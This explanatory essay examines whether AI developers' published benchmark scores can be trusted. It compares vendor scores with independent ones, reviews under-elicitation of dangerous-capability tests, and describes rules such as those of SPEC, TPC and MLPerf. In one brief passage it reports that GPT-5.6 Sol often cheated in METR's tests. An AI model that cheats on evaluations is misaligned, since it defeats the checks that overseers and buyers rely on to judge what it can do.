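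Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors but had different funders, to rule out the possibility that companies simply pay for trials of better drugs. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Most of the effect came from differences in which trials were published. Differences in dose and patients explained little of it, so the faults that Heres and colleagues noticed may have mattered less than they suspected. The effect was smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

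Recent clinical trials show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92.1% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with about 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both figures may be higher than for trials in general.

Different companies had tested the same pairs of drugs, so medical researchers could compare which drug won in each company's tests. Most studies of AI benchmarks have been narrower, checking whether an outsider gets the same score as the developer.

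### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published GPQA Diamond score with its own result. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the two scores differed only by chance.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap (points) | Standard error | p-value |
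|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

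None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had used majority voting to raise their scores.

But six of the eight gaps are positive, and the average of all eight is about 0.7 points. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, six or more would be positive about 14% of the time. The Mistral figure doesn't really belong in the table, because Mistral had published no score and Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral endorsed. Without it, six of seven gaps are positive, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and the average rises to 1.1 points.

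A separate test for each model can detect only a large bias. To count as significant, a gap must be nearly twice its standard error, a threshold of 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.1. A developer could therefore have added 3 points to any of these scores without failing the test. The average of the eight gaps is more precise, with a standard error of about 1.0 point, and is compatible with an average bias between −1.2 and +2.5 points.

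Those limits are rough. Epoch AI treated each published score as exact, which understates the noise. But its standard errors may overstate the noise, because they are about as large as chance in the selection of questions would produce. The developer used the same 198 questions, so much of that chance variation affects both scores equally and cancels out.

The choice of models also matters. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a 10-point gap, is missing because Anthropic had a better model by the time of the comparison. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest positive gap of the models included, but it is well within the noise. Meta reported a reasonably accurate score for Maverick here even though it had entered a different version of the model on Chatbot Arena, so an accurate result on one benchmark is weak evidence about a developer's other claims.

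### Donahue's 194 pairs

A larger comparison found much more inflation. In SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, compared 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks, each pairing a developer's own score with an outsider's score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6).

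Donahue was mainly studying the gap between American and Chinese AI, so the project also checked whether Chinese developers exaggerate more than American ones. It found no significant difference. SPAR gives a p-value of 0.29, while Donahue gives 0.13 in a description of the same project. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two groups are equally accurate.

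Matching scores from different sources was the hardest part, because the same model can have a different name in each. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis, 2,315 developers' scores collected by the website LLM Stats, and 353 from Epoch AI's database, about half of which also came from developers. An AI model grouped the names of companies, then the names of each company's models, and gave every match a confidence rating between 0 and 1. If the rating was below 0.85, the project repeated the question three times with increasingly random settings and accepted the match only if all three answers agreed. It matched benchmark names in the same way, treating the 2024 and 2025 editions of a mathematics competition as different tests.

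Each pair then went through checks on whether the model, the benchmark and the testing method were the same, which determined its quality tier:

- **Gold:** all three match.
- **Silver:** one of the three is uncertain.
- **Bronze:** the testing methods are known to differ.

The project discarded pairs in which the models or benchmarks differed. It also flagged any gap more than three standard deviations from the average gap for that benchmark, since such gaps may be data-entry errors.

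A Bronze pair is weak evidence of a developer's honesty or dishonesty, because the two testers used different methods. Even a Gold pair's reliability depends on how much the developer disclosed. When the data lacked the testing conditions, a single AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether the methods matched, and it could make the same mistake repeatedly.

SPAR acknowledges 27 problems with its method. The serious ones include a bias toward reasoning models when a model has several variants, rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, and an arbitrary threshold for outliers. The bias alone could create gaps between developers' and outsiders' scores. If the method matched a developer's score for a variant that reasons at length with an outsider's score for a faster one, the difference between the variants would look like exaggeration.

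The gaps also vary widely around the average. A confidence interval this wide for 194 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, if the calculation treated the pairs as independent. The distribution is skewed, with a long tail of large positive gaps. If it were normal, roughly a third of the gaps would be negative, meaning that the outsider got the higher score. SPAR gives the example of the Chinese model MiMo-V2-Flash, with 83.7% from its developer and 83.5% from Artificial Analysis. SPAR calls this gap of 0.2 points typical of the average, which cannot be right if the average is 5.0, though it could be typical of an ordinary pair. If 150 of the pairs had no gap, for example, the other 44 would need an average gap of 22 points to produce the same overall result.

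Subtracting 5 points from every launch score would therefore be a poor correction. But comparing one model's launch score with another's result on an independent leaderboard still gives the first model an advantage of about 5 points on average. When a table uses each maker's own score for its own model, similar amounts of inflation largely cancel out.

### How both results can be true

The two studies disagree by more than chance can easily explain, since Epoch AI's data make an average bias of 5 points on GPQA Diamond very unlikely. But they covered different material. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so the choice of scaffold has little effect on scores. On programming tasks, changing the scaffold can shift a score by up to 15 points, so two honest testers can get very different scores. If a quarter of Donahue's pairs came from tests like GPQA and had an average gap of 1 point, the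 rest would need an average gap of only 6.3 points to bring the overall average to 5.0.

The models differed too. Epoch AI compared only one leading model per developer, and developers may take more care with those models because many outsiders will check their scores. A sample of 194 pairs includes less prominent models but still leaves out any model that nobody outside the company tested.

Outside testers can also run a model badly. Suppose a developer correctly reports 80%, but 5% of the outside tester's requests fail and count as wrong answers. The tester will get 76%, and the developer will appear to have exaggerated by 4 points. Most technical faults lower a score, so they make developers' claims look more inflated than they are. Epoch AI normally fixes such failures before publishing, whereas Donahue had to use whatever scores were available.

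The scoring program can also contain errors. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark that accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". After researchers corrected flawed benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place in one ranking. A developer that has fixed such an error may publish a higher score than an outside tester using the original program, and the developer's score will be more accurate.

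Launch scores appear to be informative even if they are somewhat too high. LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* compares developers' combined programming scores for 49 models with a combined measure of verified benchmarks, community results and votes on the LLM Stats website. The correlation is 0.79, so the developers' scores account for about 63% of the variation in the outside evidence.

The correlation varied much more between individual benchmarks. It was 0.69 across 23 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but −0.04 across 11 models on LiveCodeBench. A model's published LiveCodeBench score therefore gave almost no indication of how the model would do elsewhere, though with only 11 models, that may partly be chance.

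LLM Stats also lists an average gap for each company, including +0.45 for DeepSeek, +0.05 for Anthropic and −0.10 for OpenAI. These figures are not percentage points. They measure how far a company's claims lie above or below the general relationship between claims and outside evidence. If every company exaggerated by the same amount, all the gaps could be zero, so OpenAI's negative figure doesn't prove that it understates its results. DeepSeek's figure is based on only four models.

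### How often anyone checks

Both studies depend on the small share of results that more than one party has reported. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party.

Most of the results came from someone other than the developer, many of them from public leaderboards whose operators test models themselves. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, 12.5% on general benchmarks, and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Buyers therefore have the fewest outside checks on agentic results, which most need checking because the scaffold affects them most.

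Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of scores in which at least two organisations had used the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The share was only 7.2% when counted across all combinations of a model and a benchmark with more than one reporting party, about 900 in total.

A difference of this kind doesn't prove that a vendor inflated its score. The count includes gaps in both directions, so a developer that reported a lower score than everyone else would add to it. Two organisations can also disagree about a model that neither made. And the threshold is the same for every benchmark, however noisy. On a 30-question mathematics test, two runs that differ by two questions are 6.7 points apart, which would exceed the threshold.

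Often nobody can tell why two scores differ, because the reports omit the test settings. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic details needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature and the maximum answer length, and found at least one missing in 96.5% of cases. For 180 combinations with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of these details, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published the details where the project's software did not search. Even so, the result weakens Donahue's check on testing methods, because an AI model cannot reliably confirm that two tests used the same method when one side has not described its own.

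### Reflection 70B

Some claims fail so badly that small differences in method hardly matter. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open model. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. Anyone could download it, and within days outside testers reported they could not reproduce the announced scores. Artificial Analysis found that it did no better on the MMLU benchmark than the older Llama 3 70B, and worse than the Llama 3.1 model it was based on.

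Shumer said something had gone wrong when the company uploaded the files. Artificial Analysis then tested a version through a private connection and got much better results, though not as good as the advertised ones. It could not verify which model it was testing. Glaive, the company that had supplied the training data, later reported that a bug in its testing code had inflated some of the original scores.

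The affair shows that it is useful for outsiders to have the model itself. If Shumer had offered only the private connection, testers would have found a modest gap and could have blamed it on their settings. o3's much larger gap on FrontierMath came to light only months later because OpenAI had announced the result long before it released a model.

### US government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models from American and Chinese companies. In May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. In CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

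This six-month difference could exist even if every score DeepSeek published were reproducible, because CAISI did not simply rerun DeepSeek's benchmarks. CAISI's tests cover cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and some of them are not public. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known benchmarks, or the training data may have contained their questions. DeepSeek may also have chosen benchmarks that suit its model, while CAISI may have chosen ones that suit American models. Outsiders cannot check these explanations against the private tests.

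CAISI's results for another Chinese model were closer to the developer's claims. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. In its July assessment, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It rated the model's overall ability as on par with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and below that of the best American models. Z.ai has a great deal to gain from good scores. Its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public to $65 billion in July 2026, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

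CAISI also has an interest in the results. It is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and administers the controls on exporting advanced chips to China, so a finding that Chinese models are far behind suits the department's policies. Some signs suggest that this did not determine the results. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher, even though CAISI had chosen GPT-5.4 mini as the American model that competed best on cost.

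Epoch AI, a research group outside government, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 falls within that range, while the two months implied by DeepSeek's figures would be smaller than any gap Epoch AI found. But Epoch AI's estimate predates V4, so it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek had caught up. Epoch AI's database also includes many scores that developers reported themselves.

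Testers outside government need funding, and *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that no single funder should be essential to a testing organisation and that AI companies should hold none of its board seats. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath shows why such independence matters. A tester with no financial ties can still favour a surprising result, because finding that a famous model falls short attracts more attention than confirming the company's claim. It therefore helps to ask what a tester would have gained from the opposite result.

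### When a low score suits the developer

AI companies also test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. They use the results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. A high score can mean delay and expense, so developers have an incentive to get low scores, the reverse of the usual one. A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything if it gives the model poor tools, too little time or only one attempt. Researchers call getting a model's best performance "elicitation".

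Anthropic and METR got different scores for the same model on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. In early 2025 Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of the benchmark and 0.21 for its predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR had already obtained 0.51 for the older model on the same tasks. The apparent progress between the two models was 0.03, a tenth of the difference between Anthropic's and METR's scores for the older one.

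The older model is the same one whose published GPQA Diamond score was 10 points above Epoch AI's. Anthropic's score was therefore higher than the outside tester's on a benchmark that helped to sell the model, and lower on one that could have restricted it. Two results can't establish a motive. A safety team with a deadline may just have spent less time on its scaffold than METR, which designed the second benchmark and knew it well. Whatever the reason, readers of Anthropic's results saw a more favorable picture of the model than the outside tests gave.

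Other developers' tests have shown even larger differences:

| Test | First score | Later or outside score |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR, earlier) |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | about 0.15 (one attempt) | about 0.72 (several attempts) |
| One set of Meta's cybersecurity tests | 5% (Meta) | 100% (other researchers) |

Google DeepMind recalculated its own score. Allowing several attempts makes sense in a test of AI research, where the user can often run every solution and keep the best. Meta had used its low scores to argue that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. The scores did not support that conclusion, though it was probably still right because the tests were fairly easy.

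Readers need both better elicitation and a threshold set in advance, because without the threshold a developer can describe almost any score as reassuring. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 had matched or clearly beaten human experts on three of four biology tests. It concluded that the model was close to OpenAI's threshold for high risk but had not crossed it, and did not explain what results would have led to the opposite conclusion.

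A company has less reason to understate a dangerous ability when it can sell that ability as a feature. Customers who defend computer networks want a model that can find weaknesses, and OpenAI advertised Astra's 100% on ExploitBench at launch.

Independent tests are better at disproving low scores than high ones. If a developer reports a low score and an outsider gets a much higher one without cheating, the developer's estimate was too low, as METR's score of 0.51 showed for RE-Bench. But if a developer reports a high score and an outsider gets a lower one, the outsider may have used worse settings, which is why Epoch AI's FrontierMath result for o3 could not disprove OpenAI's. A buyer should give more weight to the outsider's lower score, because it is closer to what an ordinary user can expect. Someone assessing danger should give more weight to the highest credible score, because a determined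 attacker may also find better settings.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. A buyer can count runs in which a model cheats as failures, but a safety assessor can't dismiss them, because a model that ignores the rules to reach its goal may be dangerous.

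## Rules that make a comparison credible

Outside testers usually publish after a launch, when the vendor's figures have already spread. Makers of processors, databases and browsers make their own tests more trustworthy from the start by using run rules, which specify in writing how a firm may run, tune and report a benchmark.

In the benchmark systems for processors, databases and AI hardware, each firm tests its own product and readers compare the results. No firm has to set up a rival's product, and each has good reason to tune its own well.

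### SPEC: competitors check each other

A firm that wants a score on SPEC CPU, the usual processor benchmark, supplies a computer and a compiler. SPEC supplies the programs as source code, along with software that builds and runs them, checks their answers and calculates the score. The firm may change the source code only in rare cases. SPEC's run rules require the firm either to run each program three times and report the median, or to run it twice and report the slower time. In 2021, Snowflake ran its queries twice and published the faster run, which these rules would have forbidden.

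Every published result must include a "base" score, measured with one set of compiler options for all the programs in a suite. The firm may add a "peak" score, measured with different options for each program. The vendor that chose 18 options for a single program in the 1992 suite could still do so today, but only for the peak score. The base score is the better guide for most buyers, since few will tune each program separately.

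Base does not end tuning altogether. A firm may try many sets of options on the benchmark and keep the best one, a practice known as flag mining. The rules explicitly exempt it from their ban on "benchmark specials", which are methods so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that they would not reasonably help independently written software. Two objective tests identify a special:

- **Test A.** A method is a special if it recognises a SPEC program by its name or similar information, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or if the method depends on knowledge that could only have come from the benchmark.
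- **Test B.** A method is not a special if it makes at least one independent, real program more than 1.75% faster, judged by the median of ten runs with and without it.

If a method meets both descriptions or neither, SPEC considers softer evidence, such as whether an open-source compiler project has accepted the method. The two tests quantify the questions Weicker asked in 1995. Intel's xalancbmk optimisation, which relied on prior knowledge of the benchmark, fits test A. But the threshold in test B is low. A method that doubled the speed of one SPEC program and made one outside program 2% faster would pass, unless a rival showed that it also met test A.

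SPEC employs no independent auditor and openly assumes that testers are honest. A committee that includes competitors such as AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA reviews each result before SPEC posts it online. A firm can skip the review and publish elsewhere, but any SPEC member can then demand the raw file, which records the full configuration. The firm has ten working days to hand it over, and the contents become public. SPEC gives the example of a company that claims a score of 1,000. A rival requests the file, finds that the company used 50 chips, and can then advertise its own score of 999 with 25 chips.

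After a breach, SPEC can order a new run, require the firm to make an optimisation more general, or warn readers, as it did over xalancbmk. Review by competitors is good at catching undisclosed hardware and odd settings, which show up in the file, but less good at catching tricks inside a compiler.

SPEC requires anyone who cannot follow its rules to mark every figure as an estimate, right beside the number. Its examples of bad practice include small, light grey lettering on the dark grey background of a three-metre poster. ServeTheHome followed this requirement when it tested the newest suite, and told readers to treat its scores as estimates only.

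That suite, SPEC CPU 2026, appeared in May and is the first replacement in nine years, according to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*. The committee considered more than 70 applications and chose 38, which became 52 benchmarks, up from 43 (some applications appear in more than one form). It added programs including a Python interpreter and the SQLite database, and dropped the Blender renderer and a video encoder. SPEC (2026) also quadrupled the memory for some tests to 64 gigabytes and added a category for results from open-source compilers. The new category may help credibility most, because rivals can read an open-source compiler's code and look for specials.

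One program can still influence a suite's score, because SPEC averages each suite separately and no suite has more than 14 programs. A ninefold gain on one program, like the one on matrix300, would raise its suite's score by at least 17% (9^(1/14) ≈ 1.17), compared with 25% in the ten-program suite of 1989.

### TPC: an auditor approves the result first

The TPC has stricter rules than SPEC because its members learned that disclosure alone was not enough. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) describes abuses in the mid-1980s, when database companies advertised their scores on TP1, a test of cash-machine transactions that originated at IBM. TP1 inflated the scores by leaving out the network and the time customers spend at the machine, and nobody supervised the tests.

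In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a better test, DebitCredit. It included the network and the users, which earlier testing had left out, and required vendors to state the system's full cost, including five years of maintenance. Nobody enforced these requirements, so vendors ran DebitCredit without the ones that lowered their scores. In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC).

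The council's first benchmark, TPC-A, came with a full disclosure report that made all the test data public. Each result also included a price per unit of speed. The first system tested managed 33 transactions per second at $25,500 per transaction per second, or about $840,000 in total. The fastest ever recorded managed 3,692 at $4,873, or about $18 million. It was 112 times as fast and cost 21 times as much, so buyers got about five times as much speed per dollar. Shanley, who worked for the TPC, acknowledges that some of the gain came from vendors learning how to score well on the test.

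The price rule gave vendors a new way to game the results, since a vendor that can't make its system faster can still try to make it look cheaper. IT Jungle (2004) considered pricing the source of some of the worst gaming on TPC-C, a later benchmark.

The TPC adopted most of its other rules after a particular failure. Rivals began to complain about published results, so in 1990 and 1991 the council set up a board to investigate challenges. The full council votes on the board's findings and immediately removes any result with a major breach. Companies then exaggerated valid results in their advertisements, so the council adopted fair-use rules in June 1991. It has since fined firms for serious violations.

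In April 1993, the consulting firm Standish Group accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database solely to raise its TPC-A score. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which did not mention such features, known as benchmark specials. The TPC never ruled on the accusation, but that September it banned benchmark specials, its most important rule change. The ban took effect in June 1994, and Oracle withdrew all its results by October rather than test the feature against it.

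The TPC also decided that removing a bad result after publication came too late for the competitors it had hurt. Since late 1993, the council has required an auditor it has certified to approve each test before the vendor submits or advertises the result. Shanley believed this stopped most bad results, but gave no count and had an interest in the system's reputation. The audit covers only the test, so a vendor can still print an unaudited comparison in the same press release, as Databricks did in 2021.

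### MLPerf: competitors vote

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests the hardware and software that train and run AI models, not how capable the models are. It has two main divisions. In the closed division, every firm must use the same AI model so that differences in results come from the hardware, according to Intel's *What is MLPerf?*. The open division allows new model designs and training methods. The training benchmark measures how long a system takes to reach a set accuracy. According to Dell Technologies, firms could easily inflate a measure of data processed per second by using larger batches.

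Competitors review one another's entries before publication. The submission rules from MLCommons, in a version from May 2024, set out a schedule of about four weeks:

1. All firms submit their code, logs and system descriptions by the same deadline, and half an hour later everyone receives a summary of the results.
2. The firms have a week to examine each other's entries and file objections.
3. In the second week, the accused firms respond and the committee decides.
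4. In the third week, firms correct their entries or withdraw them.
5. MLCommons publishes the remaining results in the fourth week.

Each firm that submitted an entry has one vote, even on objections to that entry. MLCommons calls this a "balance of interests" and expects rivals to outvote a firm that defends a bad result. A two-thirds majority can exclude an entry as deceptive. A neutral official breaks ties, or a random number generator does if no such official is available.

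The committee can overlook faults that change performance by less than 2%, so a lead of 1% is weak evidence even after review. Its deliberations are also confidential. The larger weakness is that a firm can withdraw a result because it lost, without the public learning of it. Each firm sees its rivals' scores on the first day and has almost three weeks to decide whether to publish its own.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require firms to write "unverified" beside any advertised score that has not passed review. Firms may compare MLPerf scores only with other MLPerf scores from compatible versions, and must state differences in division and chip count. A violator has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can publicly name the firm, bar it from future rounds or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

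The latest MLPerf training round, version 6.1, came out on November 16, 2026. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), NVIDIA reports that it won every benchmark and that its platform was the only one with results on all of them. Each rival platform, then, was missing from at least one benchmark, which makes the sweep less impressive than it sounds.

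The same post presents results from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test of how well systems serve AI models to users. NVIDIA claims that its new Vera Rubin system produces more than ten times as much text per watt as the older GB300 "at the same response speed". A long footnote gives the details.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Review status | Provisional | Verified |
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Requests handled at once | 1,024 | 48 |
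| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Wait for first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |

The ratio is 11.1, so the claim is correct on NVIDIA's measure. But "response speed" covers only how fast text arrives once it has started. One request in ten waited more than 4.7 seconds for the first token on the new system, about twice as long as on the old one. Both systems had to deliver at least 50 tokens per second to each user, and the GB300 run exceeded that by 12%. A setting closer to the limit would probably have let it serve more users and narrowed the gap somewhat. NVIDIA could have advertised a 28-fold gain per chip but chose the lower figure. Readers can work all this out because NVIDIA published the settings, which many AI launch tables leave out.

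Endpoints accepts entries all year instead of twice a year, and MLCommons promises in *Benchmark Suite Results* that every result will be peer reviewed. Year-round entry shortens the wait, but vendors can already advertise provisional figures. NVIDIA labelled the Vera Rubin result provisional later in the text and in the footnote, but not in the opening paragraphs, where the tenfold gain first appears.

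### Speedometer 3 and JetStream 3: rivals write the test together

Browser makers instead share control of a benchmark and let anyone run it. In 2014, Apple's WebKit team wrote the first Speedometer, which tests how quickly web pages respond to users. WebKit's *Speedometer 3.0* describes how the makers of the three main browser engines (WebKit, Google's Blink and Mozilla's Gecko) took joint charge of the version released in 2024.

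The group limited its own discretion by using outside data to choose the programming toolkits for the test pages. It looked up the most common ones on the web in March 2023 and checked download figures for newer ones. The engineers also corrected the timing method, which could miss work that a browser postponed until it next redrew the page. A browser could have scored better on the old test by delaying work, without making pages feel faster.

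JetStream 3, released in March 2026, measures heavy computation in games, simulations and similar applications. Apple, Google and Mozilla added a test only when all three agreed it was valuable and representative, according to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Most tests had to reflect a complete, real task. The previous version, from 2019, contained a small test called HashSet-wasm that rewarded aggressive inlining, even though this slowed real applications. The makers had repeated a known mistake from Octane, an older benchmark, in a newer technology.

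The new suite has 12 new tests of WebAssembly, a format that lets programs written in languages such as C++ and Rust run in a browser. WebAssembly's share of the suite has risen from 7% to between 15% and 20%.

Nobody has to approve a browser score before publication, and there are no fines. Enforcement matters less here because the code is public and anyone can repeat the test for free. But requiring consensus lets each maker block a test on which its browser does badly, even if the test represents something users care about. Outsiders would see only that the suite lacks such a test.

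### The right to publish a test

These systems depend on outsiders being free to test products and report what they find, which many database licences forbid. In the early 1980s, Dina Bitton, David DeWitt and Carolyn Turbyfill of the University of Wisconsin compared several databases, and Oracle's did badly. Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* reproduces the results, in which lower scores are better. On three tests that combine two tables without an index, Oracle scored above 300, while the commercial version of Ingres scored between 1.8 and 2.6. A specialised database machine also scored above 300, but with an index it beat Oracle by a factor of at least 6.

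DeWitt told Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had called his department head to demand DeWitt's dismissal. The university refused. Oracle then banned customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent, and other companies copied the ban, now known as a DeWitt clause. Researchers often got around it by replacing a product's name with a label such as "DBMS-X", which protects the researcher but is of little use to a buyer.

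Luu quotes similar bans in the terms for Microsoft's SQL Server and Salesforce, although those terms may have changed since. IBM permitted publication if the tester disclosed the full method, used the latest updates and followed IBM's tuning advice. Those conditions are reasonable and protect IBM from the careless set-ups that Raasveldt and colleagues demonstrated. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a clause that required its consent to publish reviews and tests, but such clauses survived elsewhere.

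Databricks removed its DeWitt clause in November 2021 and announced a reciprocal rule (Olsson and Xin, *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*). If a competitor tests Databricks, Databricks may test the competitor and publish the result, whatever the competitor's licence says. Amazon and Microsoft had already adopted similar terms for their cloud services. Snowflake's terms also allowed publication of benchmark results by the time of its dispute with Databricks that month.

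Reciprocity helps vendors more than anyone else. It gives Databricks a way around a rival's benchmarking ban, but a university researcher who sells no database gains nothing from it and still needs the rival's permission. To help independent testers, vendors would have to remove these bans entirely.

The leading AI companies have been more open to benchmarking. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms in 2025 restricted the use of their models to build competing ones, but contained no general ban on publishing benchmark results. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, which it described as normal in the industry. Competitors still depend on goodwill, because an account used to test a model can also be used to collect its answers for training. Technical obstacles, such as Claude Fable 5's silent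 switch to a weaker model, have probably been a bigger problem for independent testers than contracts.

### Advertising law

Advertising law also applies to vendors that belong to no benchmark organisation. In the United States, a company can sue a competitor for a false or misleading comparison under the Lanham Act. The FTC, which brought the 2009 case against Intel, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis before making a factual claim. A vendor that claims "tests prove" its product is better has a heavier burden, because the tests must establish the claim. A competitor can win a Lanham Act suit by showing that they don't, without proving that its own product is superior.

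Lawsuits are slow, so many companies take disputes to the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body that the advertising industry supports. The advertiser has to show evidence that fits the exact wording of its claim. NAD can't impose fines, but if a company refuses to cooperate, NAD can refer it to the FTC.

In June 2025 NAD ruled on Microsoft's productivity claims for its AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft had supported the claims with a study in which 67% to 75% of users said they were more productive. NAD found that the study measured how productive people felt, which was not good evidence that they got more done. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it.

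The same reasoning would apply to many launch tables, although the case did not involve a rival product. A score that requires an unreleased model or a setting customers can't buy is poor evidence for a claim about the product on sale. Disclosing this in a footnote may not be enough if the headline gives a different impression. But an AI company may have replaced the model by the time a case ends, so the main effect of these rules is probably that lawyers check the wording in advance.

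### Slow suites and missing competitors

Following credible rules takes time and money. Shanley reports that companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, on TPC tests in the 1990s. A SPEC CPU licence costs a new commercial customer only $3,000, but the customer must also supply the hardware and expertise. These costs favour large vendors and can keep small ones out of the official results.

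Agreement also takes time. Under the 2024 rules, MLCommons starts planning a new MLPerf benchmark 28 weeks before firms submit their results, and review adds about four more, for a total of more than seven months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a coding benchmark put through the same process could be nearly saturated by the time the first reviewed results appeared.

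Strict rules also can't produce a comparison with firms that don't take part. Google kept its current AI chip out of the April 2026 round of MLPerf's inference benchmark, which measures how fast systems run finished models. It was the second round in a row without Google's latest hardware, according to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all took part but submitted results for different models, scenarios and system sizes. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) therefore describes their results as only partly comparable, even though all of them had passed review.

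Google, AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and the smaller company KRAI helped with the first demonstration of MLPerf Endpoints, according to MLCommons (2026). Firms may be more willing to take part if they can submit when a product is ready instead of waiting for a fixed date.

### What AI companies have adopted

Researchers have proposed similar rules for claims about AI models' abilities. By late 2026, companies had adopted parts of most proposals, but usually for one benchmark at a time.

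**Shared test methods.** Epoch AI recommends comparing models on a common scaffold, and ARC Prize uses one for every model it tests. But a vendor that takes part in such tests can still mix methods in its own table, as OpenAI did with Astra and Sol. MLCommons requires firms to state every relevant difference in the main text, which would have exposed that mismatch.

**Reporting standards.** The Evaluation Cards project offers a common format for results and test settings. It found that developers' entries lacked even the most basic settings, which suggests that voluntary reporting has achieved little. SPEC would reject a result with so little detail. Google publishes a methods note with its models, and OpenAI adds footnotes, but each company decides what to include.

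ARC-AGI-3 already has both public and private questions. Google DeepMind's sealed environment for confidential questions goes further, but it was still a trial in 2026.

Since the 1990s, the TPC has required an auditor to approve individual database results before publication. No leading AI company appears to have had an auditor do this for a complete launch table. METR and other organisations test some models before or soon after release, mostly for dangerous abilities, and new laws also concentrate on these. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not cover claims that one model writes better code than another.

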